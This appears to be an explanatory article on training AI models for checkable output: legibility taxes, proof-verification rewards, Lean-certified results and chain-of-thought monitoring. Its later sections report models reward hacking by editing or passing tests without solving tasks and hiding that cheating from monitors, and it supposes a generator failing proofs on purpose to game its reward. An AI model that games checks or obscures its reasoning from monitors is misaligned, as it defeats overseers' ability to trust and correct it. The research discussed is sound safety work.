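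Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became good at the problems, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. A large verifier may also be able to solve the problems itself, and would then have little use for readable steps. The researchers caution that poor settings could explain the failures at both extremes. In addition, the human judgements for the equal-sized verifier came from the flawed pilot.

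The verifier's size therefore works rather like a weight in the scoring function, because it affects how much the score favours readable solutions, though it is not in the formula. A suitable size depends on the prover, so a developer who trains a stronger prover may have to choose the verifier again.

### The size of the tax

Kim and Lee put the OpenAI model's accuracy at about 60% after checkability training and 80% after training for correctness alone, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. If checkability training achieved half the possible gain, as OpenAI reports, the starting model must have solved about 40% of the problems.

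The tax might be smaller when measured against a different baseline. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. They knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. A fair estimate would compare checkability training with the best of these earlier versions, not only with the most accurate one.

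The term "legibility tax" comes from "alignment tax", which is any extra burden of making an AI system behave as people want. Leike, who also co-wrote the OpenAI paper on checkability training, divides alignment taxes into lost performance, the cost of development, and delay before release in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The 20 points are a performance tax, but checkability training also adds to development costs and delays release because both models need several rounds of training.

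Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by how much extra computation a system needs at each use to recover the lost performance. If a model always has to generate two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike also counts a model that generates four answers on a tenth of its tasks as having a 40% tax, but by his definition it should be 30%, because the first of the four answers isn't extra.

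This measure gives a rough lower bound for the OpenAI result. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, its errors are independent, and it answers every question twice. At least one answer will be right 84% of the time, so a perfect method of choosing between them would recover the 20 points for a 100% tax. The real tax would be higher because no method of choosing is perfect and the errors are far from independent. On around a third of the test problems in each round, a model's 128 attempts were either all right or all wrong.

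The performance tax developers can accept depends on how they use the system. Leike argues that even 10% may be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or more capable model. He considers the tax less important for AI systems that do alignment research, which don't compete for customers. If such research costs 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax raises its cost to only 11% of the development cost. He thinks that in some cases a system could use 10 or even 100 times as much computation and still be worth using.

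The market argument is especially strong for legibility, because a customer who compares models by benchmark accuracy will notice the 20-point loss but not that people can catch errors more easily. The trade may be worthwhile for a customer who checks the outputs and for whom mistakes are expensive, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

### One model to solve, another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their method may overstate the tax, because the model had to work out the answer and explain it to the verifier in the same text. They propose letting one model reason in whatever way is most accurate and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable solution. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, built such a system.

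They first trained a solver, rewarding only correct answers, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The rewrite must be faithful, which here means only that it keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky version of the translator also receives the true answer and writes a convincing solution that reaches a different answer. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and training proceeds in rounds as before.

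This required a new definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the helpful prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee instead require the verifier to accept whenever the answer in the translator's solution is right. Their theorem states that, when the verifier moves first, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the strict conditions of completeness and soundness hold, so the solver can still be wrong at equilibrium.

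The translator's reward resembles signed relative convincingness. It is −2 if the translator changes the answer or if the verifier's score is no higher than the group average. Otherwise, it is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds that average, positive if the solver was right and negative if it was wrong.

The minus sign in Kim and Lee's practical reward penalises the translator for making a wrong answer especially convincing. This departs from the theorem, under whose conditions the translator would receive a higher reward for making any faithful solution more convincing, including one with a wrong answer. However, nobody tells the faithful translator which answers are wrong, so it can respond only to signs of error in the problem and the solver's text.

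They trained the solver and translator from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,024 test problems, the models gave the following shares of correct answers:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax on accuracy almost disappeared. Any translator that copies the final answer will be as accurate as the solver, even if its explanation is useless, so the 56.9% accuracy is evidence that the translator was faithful. The case for the method depends on whether its solutions became easier to check.

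Kim and Lee did not test this with people, but they observe that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured, and provide samples. In one problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator wrote a wordy solution that ended by adding 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, it gave 42 and 126 in two steps, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. At the same stage, the sneaky translator's solution had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126.

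A reader comparing those two solutions has to remember that the question asks for a total and do the last sum themselves. One sample can't show how common such gaps are, but it is a reason not to assume that shorter solutions are easier to check. A faithful translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers, which it gave on 43% of the test problems. This is a risk because explanations of wrong answers led people to accept more of them in the CSIRO experiment.

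The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator. Kirchner and colleagues compared models by compute instead, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. But a verifier this close in size to the translator may be too capable to force it to write clearly. Kim and Lee also tried a verifier a third as large and saw little improvement in legibility.

Kim and Lee's comparison with the original method is also uneven, because the baseline prover had to write its readable solution straight away, while the translator could rely on the solver's full working. They acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the baseline's low accuracy, besides having one model pursue both aims. They suggest letting the original prover reason before it writes, which would show how much of the gain comes from the separate translator.

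The baseline also used different models, a different training algorithm and different prompts from the OpenAI experiment. It stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. It achieved only about 27% of the solver's gain over the untrained model, compared with half in the OpenAI experiment. The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of splitting the work. Splitting the work also has a tax by Leike's measure, because the system has to generate two texts for every question.

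### Evidence from other models

Kim and Lee's baseline also partially replicates the OpenAI experiment. Using open models, they reproduced the loss of accuracy, but they had no human judges, so they couldn't test whether people can also follow the solutions that a small verifier can.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a conflict between accuracy and legibility in 12 existing open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave two small models part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models could continue it to the right answer. They averaged the results over many cut-off points to score how useful the reasoning is to a weaker model. The tests covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

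More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 at 81%, ranked 11th for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a highly accurate model can still produce reasoning that a weaker model can use. Shorter reasoning wasn't always more useful either. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh for usefulness, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and ranked second.

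These comparisons can't show that training for correctness caused the differences, because the models differ in many other ways. The score also uses only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so it measures whether a weaker model can follow good reasoning but not whether it can catch bad reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that higher scores predict better checking by weak models in mathematics and logic, but the effect was weaker for reasoning that depends on facts.

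*Beyond Correctness* (2026) turns a similar test into a training reward. It cuts off a solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gives the first part to another model. The model that wrote the solution earns an extra reward if the other model reaches the right answer. Unlike a verifier's score, this reward doesn't increase when a wrong answer becomes more convincing. But the model could earn it by stating the answer early, which would help the other model without making the reasoning easier to check.

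## Olympiad proofs: rewarding a model for judging its own work

An olympiad problem may ask for a proof, for example that an equation has no whole-number solutions, and an answer key can't show whether the argument holds. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs and then grades them. The model's reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment.

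Rewarding final answers doesn't work for proofs. Many olympiad problems have no final answer, and when one does, a model can reach it through faulty logic or a lucky error. Models trained this way were also poor at judging proofs and often approved ones with obvious flaws.

### A verifier, and a check on its criticisms

Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. They collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1. A sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap scored 0. The verifier's reward was:

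format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. Format is a gate that equals 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives half the full reward.

This scale already rewards ease of checking to some extent. A correct proof that skips steps scores 0.5, and the model must prove any published theorem it cites. The proof-writing model is also told to make its solution "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow". But clarity has no separate weight in the score, and someone who sees only a 0.5 can't tell whether the proof contains a mistake or only skips steps.

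The verifier's reward depended on its score and not on its criticisms, so it could give a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses on the same three-point scale, and the researchers trained another model to reproduce those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the new model's rating, so a correct score supported entirely by invented faults earned nothing.

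On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. The improvement in quality is less certain than it looks, because the model that measured it was the one whose ratings the verifier had learned to raise.

The second check is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It can therefore catch false alarms but not missed errors. Only the comparison with the expert's score can penalise those.

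Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found a similar loophole at Peking University. They rewarded verifiers for a correct yes-or-no verdict, which a random guess gets right half the time. Training sometimes reinforced repetitive or garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict, and the models could then deteriorate within five to ten training steps. To prevent this, they had another language model read the reasoning and cancel the reward if the text repeated itself, wandered or jumped to a conclusion. This model checks only how the reasoning is written, so an invented fault described in fluent prose would pass.

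### What the generator earns

With the verifier in place, Shao and colleagues trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They added a reward for accurate self-assessment:

R = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × Z)

Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

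Now s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the second check's rating of the generator's written analysis. The table shows the case where the format is correct and m has its full value of 1.

| Proof, as scored by the verifier | Generator's own score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Correct (1) | 0 | 0.76 + 0 | 0.76 |
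| Half right (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Half right (0.5) | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Failed (0) | 0 | 0 + 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Failed (0) | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the model earns the most by scoring it accurately. A correct proof earns at least 0.76, a half-right one between 0.38 and 0.62 depending on the self-assessment, and a failed one at most 0.24. An accurate self-assessment therefore can't lift a worse proof above a better one; it only breaks ties between proofs of the same quality. This holds whenever the self-assessment's weight is below one-third, because proof scores move in steps of 0.5.

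The two weights balance the quality of a proof, as a model judges it, against the accuracy of the generator's own verdict on that proof, so they don't weigh performance against ease of human verification. The verdict could help a person check the proof, since it may point to the weakest step, but Shao and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Do the weights discourage hard attempts?

Shao and colleagues don't derive the weights or report training runs with other values. The tie-breaking property applies to finished proofs. The comparison is different for a model in training, because the success of an attempt is uncertain beforehand. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, allows only scores of 0 and 1 and assumes that the second check gives accurate self-assessments full marks.

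Let p be the chance that a real attempt succeeds, and let a be the chance that the generator assesses it correctly. If the proof has weight α and the self-assessment has weight β, a real attempt earns αp + βa on average. The generator could instead write a deliberately wrong proof and list its faults, which earns β every time.

Suppose p is 5% and a is 80% on a hard problem. A real attempt then scores 0.76 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.230 on average, slightly less than the 0.24 for a deliberate failure. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the real attempt scores higher, averaging 0.125 compared with 0.10 for the deliberate failure.

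In general, a real attempt earns more when:

p > (β/α)(1 − a)

The published weights favour a real attempt only if its chance of success is above 6.3% when self-assessment is 80% accurate, or above 3.2% when it is 90% accurate. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, these thresholds fall to 2.2% and 1.1%. Better self-assessment therefore reduces the problem as effectively as a lower weight on self-assessment does.

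Instead of failing on purpose, the generator could seriously attempt every proof and always mark itself as failed, which would be accurate 95% of the time and score 0.266. But the second check gives full marks only if the faults the generator lists are real. The generator can easily describe a mistake it planted, while finding a subtle one in a serious attempt may be as hard as solving the problem. The incentive to fail on purpose is therefore strongest on problems where the generator rarely succeeds and can't find its own errors. The real scale weakens this incentive a little, because a serious attempt that falls short may still score 0.5.

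Lowering β also makes training push less strongly towards accurate self-assessment. With a weight of 0.1, a model that claims a failed proof is correct loses 0.10 instead of 0.24.

Nothing in the published results suggests that the generator learned to fail deliberately. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified real faults in its proof. This isn't conclusive, because a generator that planted errors would also identify them, but the generator's scores on difficult competitions would be hard to explain if it were planting errors.

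### Competition results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a large search in which a single model wrote and judged the proofs. The model started with 64 proofs of a problem and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total. The search then kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The model used each pairing of a proof and an analysis to write one revised proof. The search ran for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

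| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human participant scored 90. The researchers' own mathematical experts, rather than the competitions' juries, graded the proofs. Human participants in the Putnam also had no chance to write hundreds of drafts.

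In a separate comparison on 60 olympiad-style problems, the model beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. Different people graded the two systems, because Shao and colleagues took the DeepMind system's scores from an earlier paper.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than both in every category of a 91-problem set, but its own final verifier graded the proofs. A generator trained to score well with that verifier has an advantage over models that weren't, even if its proofs are no better.

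The expert grading suggests that the verifier was a good guide, since every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues don't report how many wrong proofs also passed all 64. That figure would be more useful, because it would give the verifier's false acceptance rate after a search hard enough to find its weaknesses.

### Training without human labels

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts took longer to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of proofs used to train the next verifier. The model analysed each proof many times, then ran several checks on every analysis that reported a fault. If the checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed no faults, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers discarded the remaining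 proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. The label "correct" carries the most risk, because a proof gets it when the verifier finds no faults. Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier misses an error by chance, but not when it never notices that kind of error. Training the next verifier on a proof with such an error, labelled "correct", would teach it to accept similar proofs.

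Yang and colleagues measured how far agreement between models can be trusted. They collected five judgements of each proof from three language models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches, grouped by problem source and how the proofs were produced. Twelve batches failed the audit despite the unanimous judgements. In the 18 that passed, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time on average.

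The audits took people less than 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 for labelling everything by hand. The best verifier trained on the resulting data judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly, compared with the 59% it would have scored by accepting every proof. DeepSeek's verifier is a different model, so its labels may have been better or worse than these. But the failed batches are a good reason to have people keep auditing the labels after a model takes over writing them.

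### What a formal proof settles

In formal proof, a computer program replaces the language model as verifier, and persuasive writing can't affect its verdict. An author writes the argument in a programming language such as Lean, in steps so basic that the program can check each one mechanically. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, describes the aim as taking expertise and persuasion out of the process. In the terms used earlier for verifiers, soundness is almost perfect and convincingness doesn't matter.

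OpenAI provided a large test on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts written mostly by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

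A Lean proof establishes a theorem exactly as someone stated it in Lean. If an author wants to show that an equation has no whole-number solutions but accidentally states this only for numbers below 100, Lean will accept a valid proof of the weaker claim. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), from the company blog noze, explains in discussing an earlier OpenAI release that the computer checks the proof, but a person must check that the statement is the right one.

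Some of this work can be automated. In *Updates*, a developer's blog, gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written Lean proof just because it compiles, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using two programs to test the proofs against them. A person then has to read only the statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

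A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and published a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true would be reading an argument that no computer has checked.

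Another dispute is about whether a valid theorem answers the question. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces of physics, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks, in part, for a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem and said in November that they were satisfied. But they also wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page prose proof.

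*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, rejects their conclusion about the problem. It argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which doesn't count under the official description of the prize problem unless the proof also establishes further properties. Lean can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides could accept every line of the code.

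### Correct but unreadable

Lean also doesn't measure how clear a proof is. One of OpenAI's October results is a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. But Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood this proof or almost any of the others.

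Aaronson quotes his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked another OpenAI model what one central component was supposed to do, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. She also found many citations irrelevant or confusing.

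This resembles what happened when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers to school mathematics problems, except that the verifier here is far more reliable. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so outsiders can't say whether the reward caused the poor writing. But a scoring function based only on whether the Lean code compiles would not reward better writing. By contrast, DeepSeek's three-point scale rewards proofs that set out every step, but a fallible model applies it.

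An unclear Lean proof is enough for an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. Mathematicians usually also want to know why it is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. For that they need a readable proof, and no current formal check measures readability.

### What mathematicians have found since

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. The withdrawal rate, three out of 722, is 0.4%, but this is weak evidence of how many errors remain. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found these errors in its own audit, and that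 a representative said about half of the results had appeared without full verification.

Outside experts have made slow progress. Kevin Buzzard, a formal-proof specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that have not been formalised, which are the majority.

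Opinions of the writing differ. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI slop and says he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at had better citations of other authors. Formal proof also doesn't establish whether a paper gives proper credit. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

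Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. His suggestion would in effect make formal verification a condition of publication. It would have spared readers some errors but delayed more than half of the results, many of which are probably correct.

The time needed to write formal proofs is falling quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, the company had cut the time to 30 hours. Automatic translation into Lean isn't always reliable, and experts found many errors in Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks. But if translation becomes cheap and reliable, a developer could require a Lean proof of every result and use the rest of the score to reward clarity.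 The developer would still need people to check the formal statements, and a measure of clarity that tracks whether mathematicians understand the proof.

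## Reasoning traces: whether readability belongs in the score

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It is the model's scratch work and, unlike a finished proof, isn't written for a reader. It is often readable anyway because models first learn to write from human text. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning leads to high rewards, and that reasoning usually starts out in ordinary language.

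Developers examine reasoning traces mainly to catch reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring function instead of doing the task. There is too much text for people to read, so developers use a monitor, a language model that looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability is a kind of ease of verification, but the monitor checks the model's conduct, not whether its answer is right.

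In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect cheating. While OpenAI was training one of its most advanced models on programming tasks, the model found two ways to pass the tests on almost any task without solving it. The researchers could identify both afterwards with a simple text search, so they could check the monitor's verdicts. The monitor, GPT-4o, was much weaker at programming than the model it monitored. It caught 60% of the cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. With the reasoning, the share of its alarms that the search didn't confirm rose from 19% to 23%. The 95% applies only to two crude and very common tricks, and nobody knows what share of rarer ones the monitor missed.

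### Training against the monitor

A monitor this accurate could also supply part of the reward:

R = T − λM

T is the reward for the task, M is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the weight on the monitor's verdict. The dispute is about whether λ should be zero. If it is, nothing in the score protects the reasoning's readability, and the theory discussed earlier gives reasons to expect it to decline. The monitor's verdict becomes a proxy that training optimizes if λ is above zero, so Goodhart's law applies.

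To test this with a gate, Baker and colleagues trained two versions of a less advanced model on programming tasks where they could edit the tests, although they were instructed not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. One version earned its reward by passing the tests. The other also had to avoid triggering a monitor that read only its reasoning.

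Early in training, the monitored version wrote more genuine solutions than the unmonitored version and cheated no more. With further training, it still cheated less overall, but its cheating rate was significant and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. The unmonitored version cheated more, but from about halfway through training the monitor caught nearly all of its cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model cheats on 60 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 57 of those cases. The model trained against the monitor cheats on 30, and the monitor catches one. Cheating has halved, but undetected cheating has risen from three cases to 29. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags fall from 57 to one would conclude that the problem had gone away.

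Baker and colleagues could see the difference because they had set up a form of cheating they knew how to detect. If developers had a similar way to detect cheating on every task, they could use the monitor as a reward and stop before the damage began. Where they don't, Baker and colleagues think it may be safer to leave the reasoning out of the reward.

A developer can also leave the monitor out of training and use it afterward to reject flagged attempts and ask for new ones. This kept cheating rare among the ordinary model's accepted attempts. But midway through training, that model often couldn't produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

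A developer who leaves the reasoning alone must release a slightly weaker model, or spend more on computing, to keep the reasoning monitorable. Baker and colleagues call this the monitorability tax. The developer gives up the early gains from training against the monitor, and may also have to give up savings from shorter reasoning. Some pressures on the reasoning are easier to avoid. If users want to see it, a separate model can write a summary, much as Kim and Lee separate the translator from the solver.

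The experiment was limited to simple cheating, and the monitor would also have caught much of it by looking at the model's actions. Models may find it hard to carry out more complex cheating without reasoning about it openly, although Baker and colleagues expect them to get better at this.

### When the two rewards conflict

Rewarding a model's reasoning is most dangerous when the model can't earn both the task reward and the reasoning reward while describing its plan honestly. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, cheating was the easiest way to pass the tests, and the monitor penalised any mention of it. A reward for reasoning in one language creates no such conflict, because a model can describe any plan in that language. A reward for valid steps in a derivation may even help, since valid steps tend to produce better answers.

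Training experiments with a programming task and a coin-flip puzzle fit this account. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may be why some studies of training on reasoning found no damage. But developers can apply the rule only if they know where cheating earns reward, in which case they would usually fix the task instead.

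Even removing every reward on reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at ICLR 2026, identifies two ways that rewarding only outputs can affect reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. And because the reasoning comes first and influences the output, rewarding safe-looking outputs also reinforces the safe-looking reasoning that tends to precede them. The paper proposes a remedy for each and reports that they improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. If that holds for larger models, part of the tradeoff between monitorability and performance is avoidable.

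### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, keep the monitor in the reward and add another term to counteract the damage. The new term is higher when a model's reasoning makes its output easier to predict. For a question x, reasoning z and output o, it is based on:

log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | zₖ, x) over all attempts k]

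Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. The first part of the formula measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second measures how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all the attempts. With only four attempts, for example, if an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the result is about 0.83. If the probability is 0.5 after all four, the reasoning is uninformative and the result is zero.

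This reward doesn't require anyone to label cheating, and it doesn't favor reasoning that looks innocent. It estimates mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the reasoning adds about the property of interest, such as cheating. If I is 0.02, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points. But their reward measures information about the whole output, so reasoning could increase it by revealing how a program will name its variables, even if that doesn't help a monitor tell whether the program cheats.

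They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with known flaws in the score. In programming, the model could see the two tests that determined its reward, while a third, hidden test checked for a general solution. In mathematics, any negative number earned the full reward. In the third task, the model translated theorems into Lean and earned the reward for anything that compiled, even if it was empty.

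Adding the monitor to the reward made its verdicts less accurate on all three tasks. In programming, the model cheated less for about 400 steps and then began cheating again without being detected, much as in the OpenAI experiment. In mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. With the information reward added, the monitor stayed accurate in programming and mathematics, and the model stopped cheating in programming and never started in mathematics. The method worked less well in Lean, where the model cheated less but didn't stop.

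Anwar and colleagues also had a language model rate the final reasoning using two measures from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Both run from 0 to 4. The coverage scores were:

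| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in all nine cases. Reasoning that misled the monitor was as easy to read as reasoning that didn't, so rewarding readability would have changed almost nothing. Coverage is more useful, but in mathematics it is barely different for the model that fooled the monitor and the one that didn't. Emmons and colleagues recommend these measures only as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

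The method is promising, but the results don't yet justify including monitors in a leading model's reward. The models were small, and the researchers had encouraged them to try cheating. The multiplier on the information reward ranged from 3 in mathematics to 30 in Lean, so a developer would have to tune it for each task.

The information reward may also lower task performance. In a test on science questions, a model with 120 billion parameters scored 81.6% with the information reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone. The gap mostly disappeared under two other prompts that described the grader's criteria, so the loss may not be real. However, one of those prompts raised the share of reasoning texts that repeated the answer at least twice from 3.8% to 55.1%. The repetition raised the estimated information only modestly, and the model openly tried to game the grader in about 1% of cases.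 Anwar and colleagues accept that a model could game the reward in theory.

### What ordinary training does to the reasoning

If training for correct answers made reasoning easier to monitor, developers could leave λ at zero and lose nothing. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and then stayed roughly level, but it warns that much larger runs might reduce it.

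Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the effect depends on the training data. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, only on tasks with checkable results. In most of their tests, they planted a hint in a question and had a monitor judge from the reasoning whether the model had used it. Their score is the share of hint use that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without hint use that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that is right 80% of the time in both groups scores 0.64.

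| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best result from the first 300 steps. Still, mathematics and science, which are typical subjects for training on checkable answers, gave no lasting improvement after that. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning on programming questions considerably harder to monitor.

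Training models to follow instructions with stated constraints gave the largest early gain. Adding 600 steps of it after other training raised the larger model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64, although the longer training could explain some of that increase. On its own, this data didn't steadily improve performance on other tasks. More capable models weren't consistently easier to monitor either, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

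Xiong and colleagues link the gains to narrower, more predictable responses and closer attention to the question. They found no sign that the answers depended more on the reasoning. A model might therefore mention planted hints more often without its reasoning becoming a better record of how it reached the answer.

### Measuring the tax

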